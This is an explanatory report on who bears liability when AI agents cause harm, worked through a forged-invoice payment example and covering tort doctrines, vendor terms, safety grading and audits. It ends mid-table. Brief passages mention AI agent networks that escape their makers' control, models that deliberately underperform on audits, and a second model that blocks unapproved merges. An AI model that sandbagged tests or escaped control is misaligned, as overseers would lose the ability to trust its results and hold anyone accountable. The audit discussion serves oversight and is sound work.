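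The accounting firm might stop checking payments if the developer always pays for losses. Herbosch would address this by reducing the developer's liability in proportion to the deployer's own carelessness, a rule known as comparative negligence. He sees a harder problem when some of a product's benefit goes to other people, because a developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may hold back a product that would have made society better off. This worry is serious for a car that prevents accidents to strangers, but it seems much weaker for a payment agent, because most of the benefit goes to the firm that buys it and the developer can add the expected losses to the price.

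### No-fault liability for whoever runs the model

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would instead place strict liability on whoever deploys a model, as if they had taken its actions themselves. Anthropic would be responsible if it ran its model Claude on Google's hardware, but Google would be responsible if it ran Kimi, a Chinese open model, on that same hardware. An individual who ran DeepSeek would likewise be responsible for what it did. Deployers of open models could not avoid liability by blaming the developer.

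A commenter on the post makes a good argument against negligence. Negligence liability can discourage companies from testing their models, because a company that finds a weakness and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself. Under no-fault liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew about the weakness, so it has a strong reason to test.

The post justifies its rule by saying that the single party most capable of preventing harm should bear full responsibility. In the payment case, however, the rule seems to assign responsibility to the hosting company, which runs the model but can't set the agent's spending limit or phone a supplier. The company that runs a model is often not the one best able to prevent the harm.

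Most of the other objections concern the post's proposal to include criminal liability. One commenter accepts that a dog's owner should pay the medical bills when it bites someone, but finds it absurd to treat the owner as though he had done the biting. The author replies that an AI is more like an employee than a dog, and that companies would usually face fines rather than prison. Another commenter points out that prosecutors rarely charge a company over one-off misconduct by an ordinary employee. The criminal part of the proposal therefore looks weak, but these objections are not arguments against making the company pay compensation.

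A more practical problem is that a company could run its riskiest models through a subsidiary with no assets. Another commenter suggests compulsory insurance, like that for cars. This would largely solve the problem, although insurers have little experience pricing the risk of agents.

### Vicarious liability

Employers have to compensate people whom their employees wrongfully harm in the course of their work, even if the employers themselves were careful. Lior and Mihailis Diamantis, both cited by Herbosch, have applied this model to AI. If a human bookkeeper had carelessly paid the forged invoice, the accounting firm would probably have been liable for her mistake, and it seems odd that the firm could avoid this by replacing her with software. But the comparison doesn't establish which company is the AI's employer. Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary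 responsibility, with a share for hosts and deployers whose choices contributed to the harm.

The UKJT rejects vicarious liability for an AI's actions. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI is not a legal person. A firm could still be vicariously liable for a human bookkeeper who carelessly misused an AI agent.

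English law can also reach a similar result through non-delegable duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. An organisation that owes such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI causes the harm the duty was meant to prevent, even if the organisation was not negligent in using the AI. It is doubtful that an accounting firm owes its clients such a duty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests the simpler answer of treating the agent as the deployer's instrument. An agent cannot owe a duty, so the duty must fall on someone else, and a deployer that can configure, constrain and shut down the agent probably has enough control to bear it.

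### Legal personality for agents

The law could also let agents own money and be sued. Companies are already legal persons, and Alicia Lai has proposed a form of corporate personhood for AI. David Vladeck has discussed personhood for much more capable systems. Herbosch objects that legislators would have to define what an agent can legally do, give it assets and find a human to represent it. If the agent needs people to represent and fund it, the client could just sue those people instead.

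Supporters could reply that a compulsory €200,000 fund for the agent would let the client recover its money without working out which of four companies was at fault. But compulsory insurance for the deployer would do the same without creating a new legal person. Separate legal personality also carries a risk for victims, because the companies behind the agent could argue that their liability is limited to the agent's fund.

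Punishing an agent is no easier. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests temporarily banning a whole family of models after one of them commits a serious offence, so that the developer loses revenue. Another replies that the ban would also shut down innocent businesses' products because of someone else's strange prompt.

Legal personality is most appealing for agents that nobody owns. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a framework by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard that sorts AI systems by risk and by whether somebody can answer for them. It borrows its categories from medieval English animal law. Low-risk systems with owners are like Pomeranians, dangerous systems with owners are like pit bulls, and low-risk systems without owners are like foxes. Dangerous systems without an accountable owner are like wolves, and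 could include a future network of agents that earns money and creates more agents. Personality might let a court seize such a network's money. However, an agent that has escaped its makers' control is unlikely to have maintained insurance or to obey a judgment.

### What prevention costs

Herbosch uses an economic approach, in which the best rule is the one that minimises the combined cost of precautions and accidents. In the payment case, suppose the client has a 2% chance each year of losing €200,000 to a forged invoice, an average loss of €4,000 a year. The accounting firm can cut the chance to 0.5% by phoning suppliers about new bank details, which costs €500 a year. The agent's developer can cut it to 1% by building a fix that costs €1,000 a year. Doing both cuts it to 0.2%.

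| Precautions | Yearly chance of loss | Average loss | Total if one firm bears the whole cost of the fix | Total per firm if 100 firms share the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | €4,000 | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| Firm's check | 0.5% | €1,000 | €1,500 | €1,500 |
| Developer's fix | 1% | €2,000 | €3,000 | €2,010 |
| Both | 0.2% | €400 | €1,900 | €910 |

If the developer has only one customer, the check alone is cheapest, at €1,500 in all. Adding the fix would save another €600 in average losses but cost €1,000. But software companies usually sell the same product many times. If 100 firms in the same position use the agent, the fix costs €10 per firm, and using both precautions is cheapest, at €910 per firm.

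Haykel argues that developers are often best placed to prevent harm, because they control the design, the training data and the safety protocols. In this example, relying on the firm alone is cheapest when it is the only customer, but with 100 customers it is worth having both the firm and the developer take care. This fits Reed and colleagues' point that users know best how they will use an AI but may not know the failure modes that companies further up the chain have found.

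With the fix in place, the firm's phone check cuts the chance of a loss from 1% to 0.2%, which saves an average of €1,600 a year. A firm that cares only about money will therefore spend €500 on the check only if it bears at least 31.25% (500/1,600) of any loss. The developer needs to bear only about 1.7%, because with the check in place, the fix saves €600 per firm for €10.

If the developer had to pay for everything, whatever the firm did, the firm would skip the check and the total would be €2,010. If the firm had to pay for everything, it would check, but the developer would have no direct reason to build the fix, and the total would be €1,500. A well-informed firm would pay €10 extra for an agent with the fix, which would bring the total back to €910. Herbosch doubts that this kind of bargaining works well for AI, because buyers often can't tell how much safer one product is than another.

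A negligence rule can also produce both precautions. If courts require both, each company takes its own precaution to avoid liability, and the client bears the remaining €400 a year on average. Strict liability for the developer, with a careless firm bearing a large enough share of the loss, leads to the same precautions but makes the developer pay the €400. If both rules work as intended, the choice between them mostly determines who bears the cost of accidents that careful companies still cause.

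The result depends heavily on three assumptions:

- **The parties know the probabilities.** If both precautions together cut the chance only to 0.4%, the firm would have to bear about 42% of the loss before it was willing to check. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for payment agents.
- **The parties can pay.** If the firm has only €50,000, it can't lose more than that. The check then saves it at most €400 a year, which is less than the €500 cost, so it won't check whatever share the law assigns to it.
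- **Courts can see the care taken.** If nobody records the phone calls, a court can't distinguish a careful firm from a careless one. A fixed division of losses, such as half each, avoids this problem, but a legislator would need to know the probabilities to choose it well.

### Degree of responsibility

A division of losses that encourages care need not match how much each party contributed to a particular loss. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures contribution as a degree of responsibility, 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. A party that was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's six voters scores 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, each voter scores 1/6, because five others would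 have to switch before one vote mattered.

Suppose three checks failed in the payment case: the agent software didn't compare the bank details with earlier invoices, the model didn't flag the forgery, and the firm didn't phone the supplier. If any one of these checks alone would have stopped the payment, k is 0 and each party scores 1. If it took two successful checks to stop the payment, one other check would have had to work before any given check made a difference, so k is 1 and each party scores 1/2.

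These scores are not shares of the loss. They add up to 3 in the first version, so a court that wanted percentages would need a further rule for dividing the loss.

The second version is legally awkward because the payment would have gone through even if any one company's check had worked, so under the usual "but for" test, none of them caused the loss. English law has an exception for cases where several parties breached their duties and contributed to one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. A claimant may then need to show only that a party "materially contributed" to the damage, and Mishcon de Reya reports that the UKJT sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. American legal theorists have a related idea, the NESS test, which asks whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility,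 and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with the structural definition of causation behind these scores.

A high score doesn't mean someone deserves blame. The bookkeeper who asked the agent to clear the month's invoices scores 1 because there would have been no payment without her request. The fraudster also scores 1. The formula doesn't account for what people knew, what they intended or what else they could have done.

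Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person would have expected to bear given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of them has a live bullet but not who. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose any one of the three checks would have prevented the loss, and the firm thought there was a 1% chance that skipping the phone call would lead to it. The firm's degree of blame is then 0.01. Courts often care more about what somebody should have known. If a warning from the firm's bank should have raised its estimate to 20%, a court applying that standard would put its degree of blame at 0.2.

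Even the causal score depends on how one models the events. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and the first rock to arrive breaks it. The child who threw that rock scores 1/2 in a simple model but can score 1 in a more detailed one. In a lawsuit, each side's expert would presumably choose the model that favored their client.

### Agents that choose other companies' agents

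Everything so far assumes that the client can list the companies involved. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that this assumption fails when agents delegate work to each other. Suppose the payment agent passes the invoice to another company's fraud-checking agent, which gets the supplier's bank details from a third company's agent. No person chose this combination, and the accounting firm may not know that the other two agents exist.

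Srinivasan argues that this strains three legal doctrines. One is the component-parts doctrine, under which a manufacturer normally chooses the parts of its product before selling it. Here the payment agent chooses them during the task, so a court would have to decide whether its developer assembled a product from parts it never specified. That question is difficult, but the developer decided to let its agent use outside agents and could have limited it to an approved list. A court can judge that decision like any other design choice. *Operational Agency* (2026) uses similar reasoning for platforms on which thousands of agents influence each other. Harm there may be impossible to trace to any one person's choices, but the operator still chose to allow unmoderated interaction.

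Her argument about employers' liability is less convincing. She writes that the doctrine applies only if the principal authorised the agent's specific actions, but employers are often liable for things their employees did without permission. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that another company's agent looks more like an independent contractor, and the law usually doesn't make a business pay for its contractors' negligence.

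Her argument is strongest on joint liability. The client would have to show that each company contributed to the loss, which is nearly impossible without a record of the agents' exchanges. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) notes that tracing an outcome to the relevant actions is hard even when only one agent is involved.

One of Srinivasan's three proposed remedies is for regulators to require a log at every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. In the example, the log would show that the third agent supplied the fraudster's account number, but not whether the fraud-checking agent should have noticed or whether the payment would have gone through anyway. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes scoring each party's responsibility for each harm from 0 to 1 along several dimensions. Its method can identify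 the parties without full records, but the scores have a causal basis only with them. Logs are therefore necessary to divide the loss fairly, but not sufficient.

She would also require a verifiable identity that connects each agent to its developer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues for tying agents to a legal principal in real time, so that the harm they cause can be traced to an identifiable person. The client would then have somebody to sue, but it could be a company with no money, or one in a country where the client can't enforce a judgment. The client also couldn't tell from the developer's name alone who set the agent's spending limit.

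The remaining remedy is a rule for dividing liability, and Srinivasan lists three options. Joint and several liability, which the Product Liability Directive already uses, would let the client collect full damages from any liable company, even one that contributed very little. Proportional liability is fairer to that company, but it depends on good logs and leaves the client without full compensation if any liable company can't pay. The last option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise.

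This presumption looks like the most useful of her proposals. The accounting firm knows whose payment agent it bought, so the client can start with that developer even if the logs are missing. The developer would have good reason to vet the agents that its own agent uses, and to keep the records it would need to shift the blame. But the presumption shouldn't put the whole loss on the developer, because the accounting firm would then have no financial reason to phone the supplier.

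## What contracts and company disclosures say

Companies in the AI value chain can divide losses in advance by contract, without waiting for a court to choose among these theories. Many of these contracts are standard terms the customer accepts without negotiating. Researchers have studied such terms in some detail for AI coding tools, whose agents now write and submit code with little supervision.

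### Terms of service for coding tools

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) analysed fourteen policy documents covering nine coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude. Two researchers independently read the documents and coded their clauses on four subjects: who owns the inputs and outputs, who is responsible and liable, how the provider may use the customer's data, and whether the wording anticipates automated or delegated use. For example, they assigned "ownership" to OpenAI's statement that users own the output, and "responsibility" to its instruction to evaluate that output for accuracy. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

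Treude found the same basic arrangement across all nine providers. They give users the rights to the output and make them responsible for its accuracy, its legality and the consequences of using it. He illustrates this with clauses from eight of the providers. For the ninth provider's tool, AWS CodeWhisperer, he lists only a 2023 service level agreement, so the evidence there looks thinner.

This is a reasonable exchange when a programmer asks for some code, reads it and decides to use it. Treude doubts that it still works when an agent carries out many steps with little supervision. The customer also gets less from it when the agent acts instead of writing. The accounting firm gains nothing from owning its agent's output if that output is a payment to a fraudster. Anthropic's consumer terms already cover this situation. They define "Actions" that the service performs, such as manipulating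 software, and leave the risk with the user.

### When permission and responsibility come apart

Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared terms like these with what coding tools technically allow an agent to do. They archived 121 items, including the documentation of four coding agents, GitHub's controls on changes to code, and eighteen policy documents from seven providers. For nine steps, from assigning a task to deploying the finished code, they recorded who may act, who acts, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

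The tools differ most clearly on merging. An agent usually submits its code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before somebody merges it into the main code. On 16 August 2026, the documentation described these rules:

| Tool | Rule for merging an agent's code |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, so a person must do it |
| Claude Code | In "auto mode", a second model blocks the merge if no human has approved the code, until a person overrides the block; outside that mode, the documentation only advises a review |
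| Cursor | An optional feature lets an agent approve pull requests below a risk level that the customer sets |
| Devin | The documentation recommends human review but does not require it |

These rules change quickly. On 1 September, GitHub announced that customers could let Copilot's code review feature approve changes too, although the option is off by default.

Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion before relying on it. If a customer turns on the approval feature, Cursor's agent evaluates the change and records an approval, but the user still answers for the result. Farrag and Saber accept that this is consistent on an ordinary reading of the contract, since people can delegate a task and remain responsible for it. They are concerned that nobody can check afterwards whether the user evaluated the suggestion. They found no documented record of the user's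 evaluation in any of the four tools. GitHub's audit log shows that somebody submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or only commented, and it keeps the entry for 180 days.

An agent's permissions can change without any change in who is responsible for its actions, because different people set the two. An engineer sets the permissions in the software and can widen them in a few seconds. The provider's lawyers write the terms that assign responsibility, and those terms treat all output alike whatever the engineer does. Farrag and Saber searched the eighteen policy documents for words naming the nine steps, such as "merge" and "deploy", and found none used in that sense. The closest match is a clause in Cursor's terms that makes the user solely responsible for the consequences of running code automatically without review.

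The same thing could happen with the payment agent if its approval step is off by default but the terms require the accounting firm to check every payment. The firm would then be responsible for a check that the product neither required nor recorded. If the firm did check some payments by eye, it would struggle to prove it.

Terms vary even within one company. GitHub expressly requires individual users to review, test and validate output, but Farrag and Saber found no such requirement in three documents for its large business customers, who are probably more likely to run agents at scale. Other laws may still impose that duty on these customers.

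Farrag and Saber's finding about missing records deserves some caution, because it is easy to be wrong when claiming that documentation lacks something. They originally made eight such claims about individual tools, and later readers refuted five. They also studied documents rather than what programmers do, but they cite a study in which researchers inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand and found no visible trace of interaction in 5.5% of the merged ones. That fits their finding, although a person can read code carefully without leaving a trace.

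### Caps, indemnities and insurance

A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. Anthropic's consumer terms, as Treude quotes them, cap the company's total liability at the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater.

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. Replit's terms require users to cover any loss Replit suffers because of their use of its platform, and Cursor and JetBrains have narrower indemnities. OpenAI promises its business customers some protection against claims about output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. Under a similar condition, an accounting firm that had switched off the approval step would probably lose its protection.

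Insurers can exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the loss with the policyholder, or with the victim if the policyholder can't pay.

Even if the agent software company was entirely at fault for the €200,000 payment, its contract with the accounting firm caps its liability at one year's fees, which are €6,000. If the firm has insurance, it pays the first €10,000 of the loss and the insurer keeps anything recovered from the software company.

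| Situation | Software company pays | Insurer pays | Accounting firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client claims from the firm; no cap | €200,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Client claims from the firm; cap, no insurance | €6,000 | €0 | €194,000 |
| Client claims from the firm; cap and insurance | €6,000 | €184,000 | €10,000 |
| Same, but the insurer excludes AI | €6,000 | €0 | €194,000 |
| Client claims from the software company; firm must indemnify it, no insurance | €0 | €0 | €200,000 |

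The last row matters because a contract binds only its parties. The client never agreed to the cap, so it could claim the full amount from the software company if the law gives it a claim, which is doubtful for purely financial loss. The indemnity lets the software company recover that amount from the firm, but only as far as the firm can pay. If the firm has €50,000, the software company is left with the other €150,000. Courts may also refuse to enforce some of these clauses. In England, for example, a court can strike down an unreasonable exclusion in a company's standard terms.

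Terms that look this one-sided don't always weaken the incentive to take care. In the earlier example with 100 customers, the developer would build its fix if it bore at least about 1.7% of any loss, and the firm would phone suppliers if it bore at least 31.25%. A €6,000 cap leaves the developer with 3% and the firm with 97%, so both would take their precautions. A $100 cap would leave the developer with almost no financial reason to build the fix.

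An insured firm bears only 5% of the loss, so it would stop phoning suppliers to check unless the insurer made that a condition of cover. An AI exclusion restores the firm's reason to check, but it also means the client gets no insurance money if the firm can't pay.

### JPMorgan's terms for customers' agents

Banks also use contracts to avoid liability for losses caused by AI agents. In October, the French trade publication ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase had warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear any losses. The bank's own terms, which predate the warning, support this report.

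JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), dated 18 March, allows the bank to treat whatever an agent does with a customer's login as if the customer had done it personally. The bank does not have to investigate whether the agent had authority. The customer must monitor the agent and is responsible if it misinterprets instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. The agreement defines an agent broadly enough to include software with no autonomy. The bank's ordinary fraud review of transfers still applies, but the bank does not commit to checking whether an agent's transactions make sense.

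The agreement covers business accounts as well as personal ones. If the accounting firm's client had banked with JPMorgan and let the agent use its login, the bank could have treated the €200,000 transfer as the client's own instruction. The client would then have had to recover the money from the firm or one of the companies behind the agent.

The bank has since restricted agents' access. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reports that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that it was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. A spokesperson added that it still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers. Here too, the agreement still makes the customer responsible for what an agent does if it gets through with their login, even though the bank doesn't want it there.

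The *Terms of use* for JPMorgan Chase's website also require agents to identify themselves and to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* argues that no language model can do this with complete reliability. A customer could therefore break the terms because her agent gave one wrong answer.

It is unclear how much of this a court would enforce. The agreement limits the bank's liability only as far as the law permits, and preserves any legal duty to act in good faith and with reasonable care. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised transfers, so their protection depends largely on whether an agent's mistaken payment counts as unauthorised. CBA, the trade association of American retail banks, argues that the limit may not apply. It compares the agent to someone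 who is given a consumer's payment card and then makes payments the consumer didn't intend. The comparison is plausible, but the association's members would save money if courts accepted it. The act doesn't protect businesses, so it wouldn't help the accounting firm or a corporate client. In the EU, as ActuIA notes, a contract cannot exclude product liability towards a victim, but that liability doesn't cover lost money.

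### The AI Safety Index

Contracts contain little about how a model developer governs itself, so outsiders depend mostly on what the company publishes. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, uses such disclosures to grade nine developers. Its summer edition covers six domains, including governance and accountability.

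That domain has four indicators. One is whether the company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. The other three are how much of the company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and whether employees can safely raise concerns in practice. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Reviewers drawn from a panel of seven experts gave each company a letter grade for the domain, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades.

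Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and even the highest-scoring companies scored at or near zero on parts of the process, such as standards for investigating a complaint. Reviewers found that some companies' conduct didn't match their policies. They marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company.

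The grades cover less than the domain's name suggests. None of the four indicators covers what a company's contracts disclaim, whether it compensates people it harms, or whether it keeps records that would help them prove a claim, so Anthropic can earn the highest grade for accountability while capping its liability to some consumers at $100. A good whistleblowing policy would help an engineer who knows that a payment agent treats any familiar letterhead as genuine, but her employer is probably not one of the nine companies graded.

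A low grade is also hard to interpret. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company that discloses little from one that does little. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful, because it can't verify companies' claims without the access an inspector would have.

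## Code audits and inspections of model developers

An inspector with access to a company's systems can check whether they match its published policies. In a code audit, someone who can read software inspects a system's source code, its configuration and the process that turns the code into a running program. In the payment case, an auditor could quickly see from the agent software company's files that the approval step for large payments is off by default. She would find it much harder to learn why the model treated the forged invoice as genuine, because nobody wrote that part of the system as code.

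### From scope to repair

Suppose an insurer will cover the accounting firm only if an auditor first examines the payment agent, and the agent software company agrees to the audit. The auditor and the company first set the scope, meaning which version she will examine and what question she will answer. The question should be one she can settle, such as "Can the agent pay into an unfamiliar bank account without a person's approval?", rather than one as vague as "Is the agent safe?" But a company can use a narrow scope to keep an auditor away from the real problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for inspecting the most advanced AI companies, therefore recommends that auditors be free to adjust the scope as they go.

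Next she needs access to the source code, its change history, the live system's settings, and a test copy she can run without moving real money. She also has to check that the code she reads is the code customers use. She can do this by building the program and comparing its digital fingerprint with the released version's, provided the build gives identical results each time. If the agent runs on the company's own servers, she has to inspect those too.

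She then follows an invoice through the code from arrival to payment. Perhaps she notices that the software compares bank details with earlier invoices only if the supplier's name matches exactly. It would treat an invoice from "Hartmann Ltd" instead of "Hartmann Limited" as coming from a new supplier and skip the comparison. She sends a forged invoice of this kind to the test copy, and the agent pays it. She found the weakness by reading the code, and the test confirms that no other safeguard catches the forgery.

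The auditor's report describes each fault, how serious it is and how to reproduce it. The company can correct factual errors in the report. It then fixes the code and lets her repeat the test. She should also check that no customer is still running the old version.

Audits of open-source software also need a private disclosure step, because attackers can read a published finding as easily as users can. Anthropic (2026) describes this step in a programme that uses Claude to look for vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. Outside security firms help sort real faults from false alarms. Maintainers then get private notice and time to release a fix before the details become public.

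### What the source code leaves open

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) lists the code audit as one of five ways to detect discrimination on internet platforms. The other four test the running service without access to its code. Researchers can survey users, send a platform many automated queries, create fake accounts, or recruit real people to try it. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that code audits would often be practical, because platforms guard their algorithms as trade secrets, publishing them could help spammers, and the code may reveal little without the data it processes.

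*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that source code is often not enough to show whether a system behaved properly, even when a company discloses all of it. No general method can determine everything a program will do from its text. The program's behaviour also depends on its inputs and on the other software around it. A reader usually can't tell whether the code she was given produced the disputed decision.

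The American diversity visa lottery, for example, picks winners at random. An expert could read the lottery software and confirm that it draws names fairly, but the code would not show whether officials ran it once or kept running it until a friend won.

Kroll and colleagues propose that an organisation publish a cryptographic commitment to its rules and any random numbers it will use, before it makes any decisions. The commitment works like a sealed envelope. The organisation can later prove that a particular decision followed from the contents, using a zero-knowledge proof if they must stay secret. This establishes what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the organisation chose its rules beforehand and applied the same ones to everybody.

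The agent software company could seal its default settings in this way with every release. It then couldn't turn on the approval step after the fraud and claim it had always been on. But the commitment would not show that the settings were sensible.

### Reading the code, testing the model

Much of an AI system is still ordinary software or text. An auditor can read the program that trained the model and sample the training data. She can also read the filters that block certain inputs and outputs, the standing instructions given to the model, and the list of tools and accounts it may use. For the payment agent, she would learn whether the instructions mention forged invoices and whether the agent's access to the bank has a limit.

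The model's weights are different, because none of their billions of numbers alone encodes the rule "trust a familiar letterhead". Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, but not well enough to list everything it will do, so the auditor has to test it.

Suppose she sends the agent 300 forged invoices and it rejects every one. If they are a random sample of the forgeries it will meet, she can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 1% of them. If it rejected every one in a test of ten, that limit would be about 26%, and in a test of ten thousand, about 0.03%. But a fraudster keeps trying until he finds a kind of forgery that works and then reuses it, so his forgeries aren't a random sample, and the failure rate on invoices nobody thought to test may matter more.

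*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can examine the model's weights and internal calculations, which lets her compute inputs likely to fool it instead of guessing them. She can also train the model further to find out whether it has abilities that its safety training merely hides. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

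White-box access gives the auditor better tests, though it does not make the weights readable. Those tests are a large advantage when checking for the most dangerous failures. An auditor who only wants to know whether a payment agent accepts crude forgeries can learn a good deal from black-box tests, which cost much less.

Brundage and colleagues add that a test is informative only if the company hasn't trained the model on the questions and the model doesn't deliberately underperform. The tested version must also be the one customers use, with the same filters and instructions.

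### Proofs in place of tests

For ordinary code, an auditor can sometimes replace tests with a mathematical proof, a method called formal verification. Someone writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it for every permitted input. This used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

AI has made it more practical to prove that software is secure. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that many other programs reuse. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see if any of them makes it crash. These tests can try only a tiny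 fraction of the possible inputs, since there are about 10^24 different inputs of just ten bytes.

Claude's task was to prove that no input could cause a crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, explains that the team automatically turned the fuzz tests into specifications. The proofs run to about 180 million lines in total, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is too much for anyone to read, but a separate program called a proof checker verifies each step. While attempting the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

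According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only 239 starting points in the 123 libraries, and only inputs under 64 megabytes. It assumes a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, and of the Linux operating system. Within those limits, the program will finish normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the fuzz tests never reach, and for most purposes they don't establish that the output is correct.

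If the payment agent uses one of these libraries to open invoices, the proof could rule out an attack in which a malformed file corrupts the program's memory and takes control of the program. It would not have prevented the €200,000 loss, because the forged invoice was a valid file.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but their point is correct. As proofs get easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to deciding what to prove. It is easy to specify that a program never crashes, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a genuine invoice.

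The same technique already helps with software for agents. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model formalise the company's own kit for building agents. The model produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. This is a good way to find bugs, but Tolmach and Klaus say it does not yet show whether the code is correct. It also falls short of an independent audit, because the company used its own model to check its own code.

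### Auditors inside the company

A company can employ its own auditors, who see far more than outsiders usually do. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an internal audit covering the whole development of an AI system. In five stages, the auditors set the scope, map the people and systems involved, collect documents, test the system, and reflect on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They start before release, when the design is still fairly easy to change or abandon.

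Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, apply the methods of corporate internal audit to today's largest developers. Internal auditors report directly to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers they examine. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of the model, audits of the systems around it (such as access controls and logs), and audits of governance (such as who can stop a release).

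Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date fastest. Major releases come about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss two or three of them. An audit of governance stays current longer and needs fewer specialists, who are scarce. In the payment case, an audit of the model could find that it was vulnerable to forged invoices, but not who knew about it. A governance audit might establish whether the model developer's own tests had shown the vulnerability, who saw the results, and why the company released the model anyway.

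The EU has built some of this into its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 8 deals with responsibility for systemic risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the four responsibilities that a company has to define and allocate:

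- Risk oversight means supervising how the company manages its risks, normally a job for the board or one of its committees.
- Risk ownership means managing the risks themselves, which falls to the executives in charge of research or products.
- Risk support and monitoring means helping those executives and keeping watch on the process, as a chief risk officer might.
- Risk assurance means telling the board whether all this is adequate, as a head of internal audit might.

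The company must describe the allocation in its safety framework, give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

The division is sensible because an executive who wants to release a model shouldn't also assure the board that it is safe. It also gives an investigator names to start with, which helps with the problem of many hands inside one company. But the assurance goes to the board, and Commitment 8 doesn't entitle the agent software company, let alone the accounting firm's client, to see it.

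Gomez and colleagues point out that the code lets companies choose between in-house and outside auditors. In-house auditors make leaks less likely, but outside auditors are more credible. A company can also combine the two by appointing an internal head of audit who hires outside specialists.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security using non-public information, and to compare developers' practices with relevant standards. They concentrate on companies that don't release their models' weights and whose models are no more than a year behind the state of the art. The proposal doesn't cover the accounting firm, but it might cover the agent software company, because adding tools to a model can count as significantly extending what it can do.

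The four AI Assurance Levels measure how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions, which depends mostly on how much she has to take on trust. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could also be highly confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Access | Length and rough cost | What it can still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
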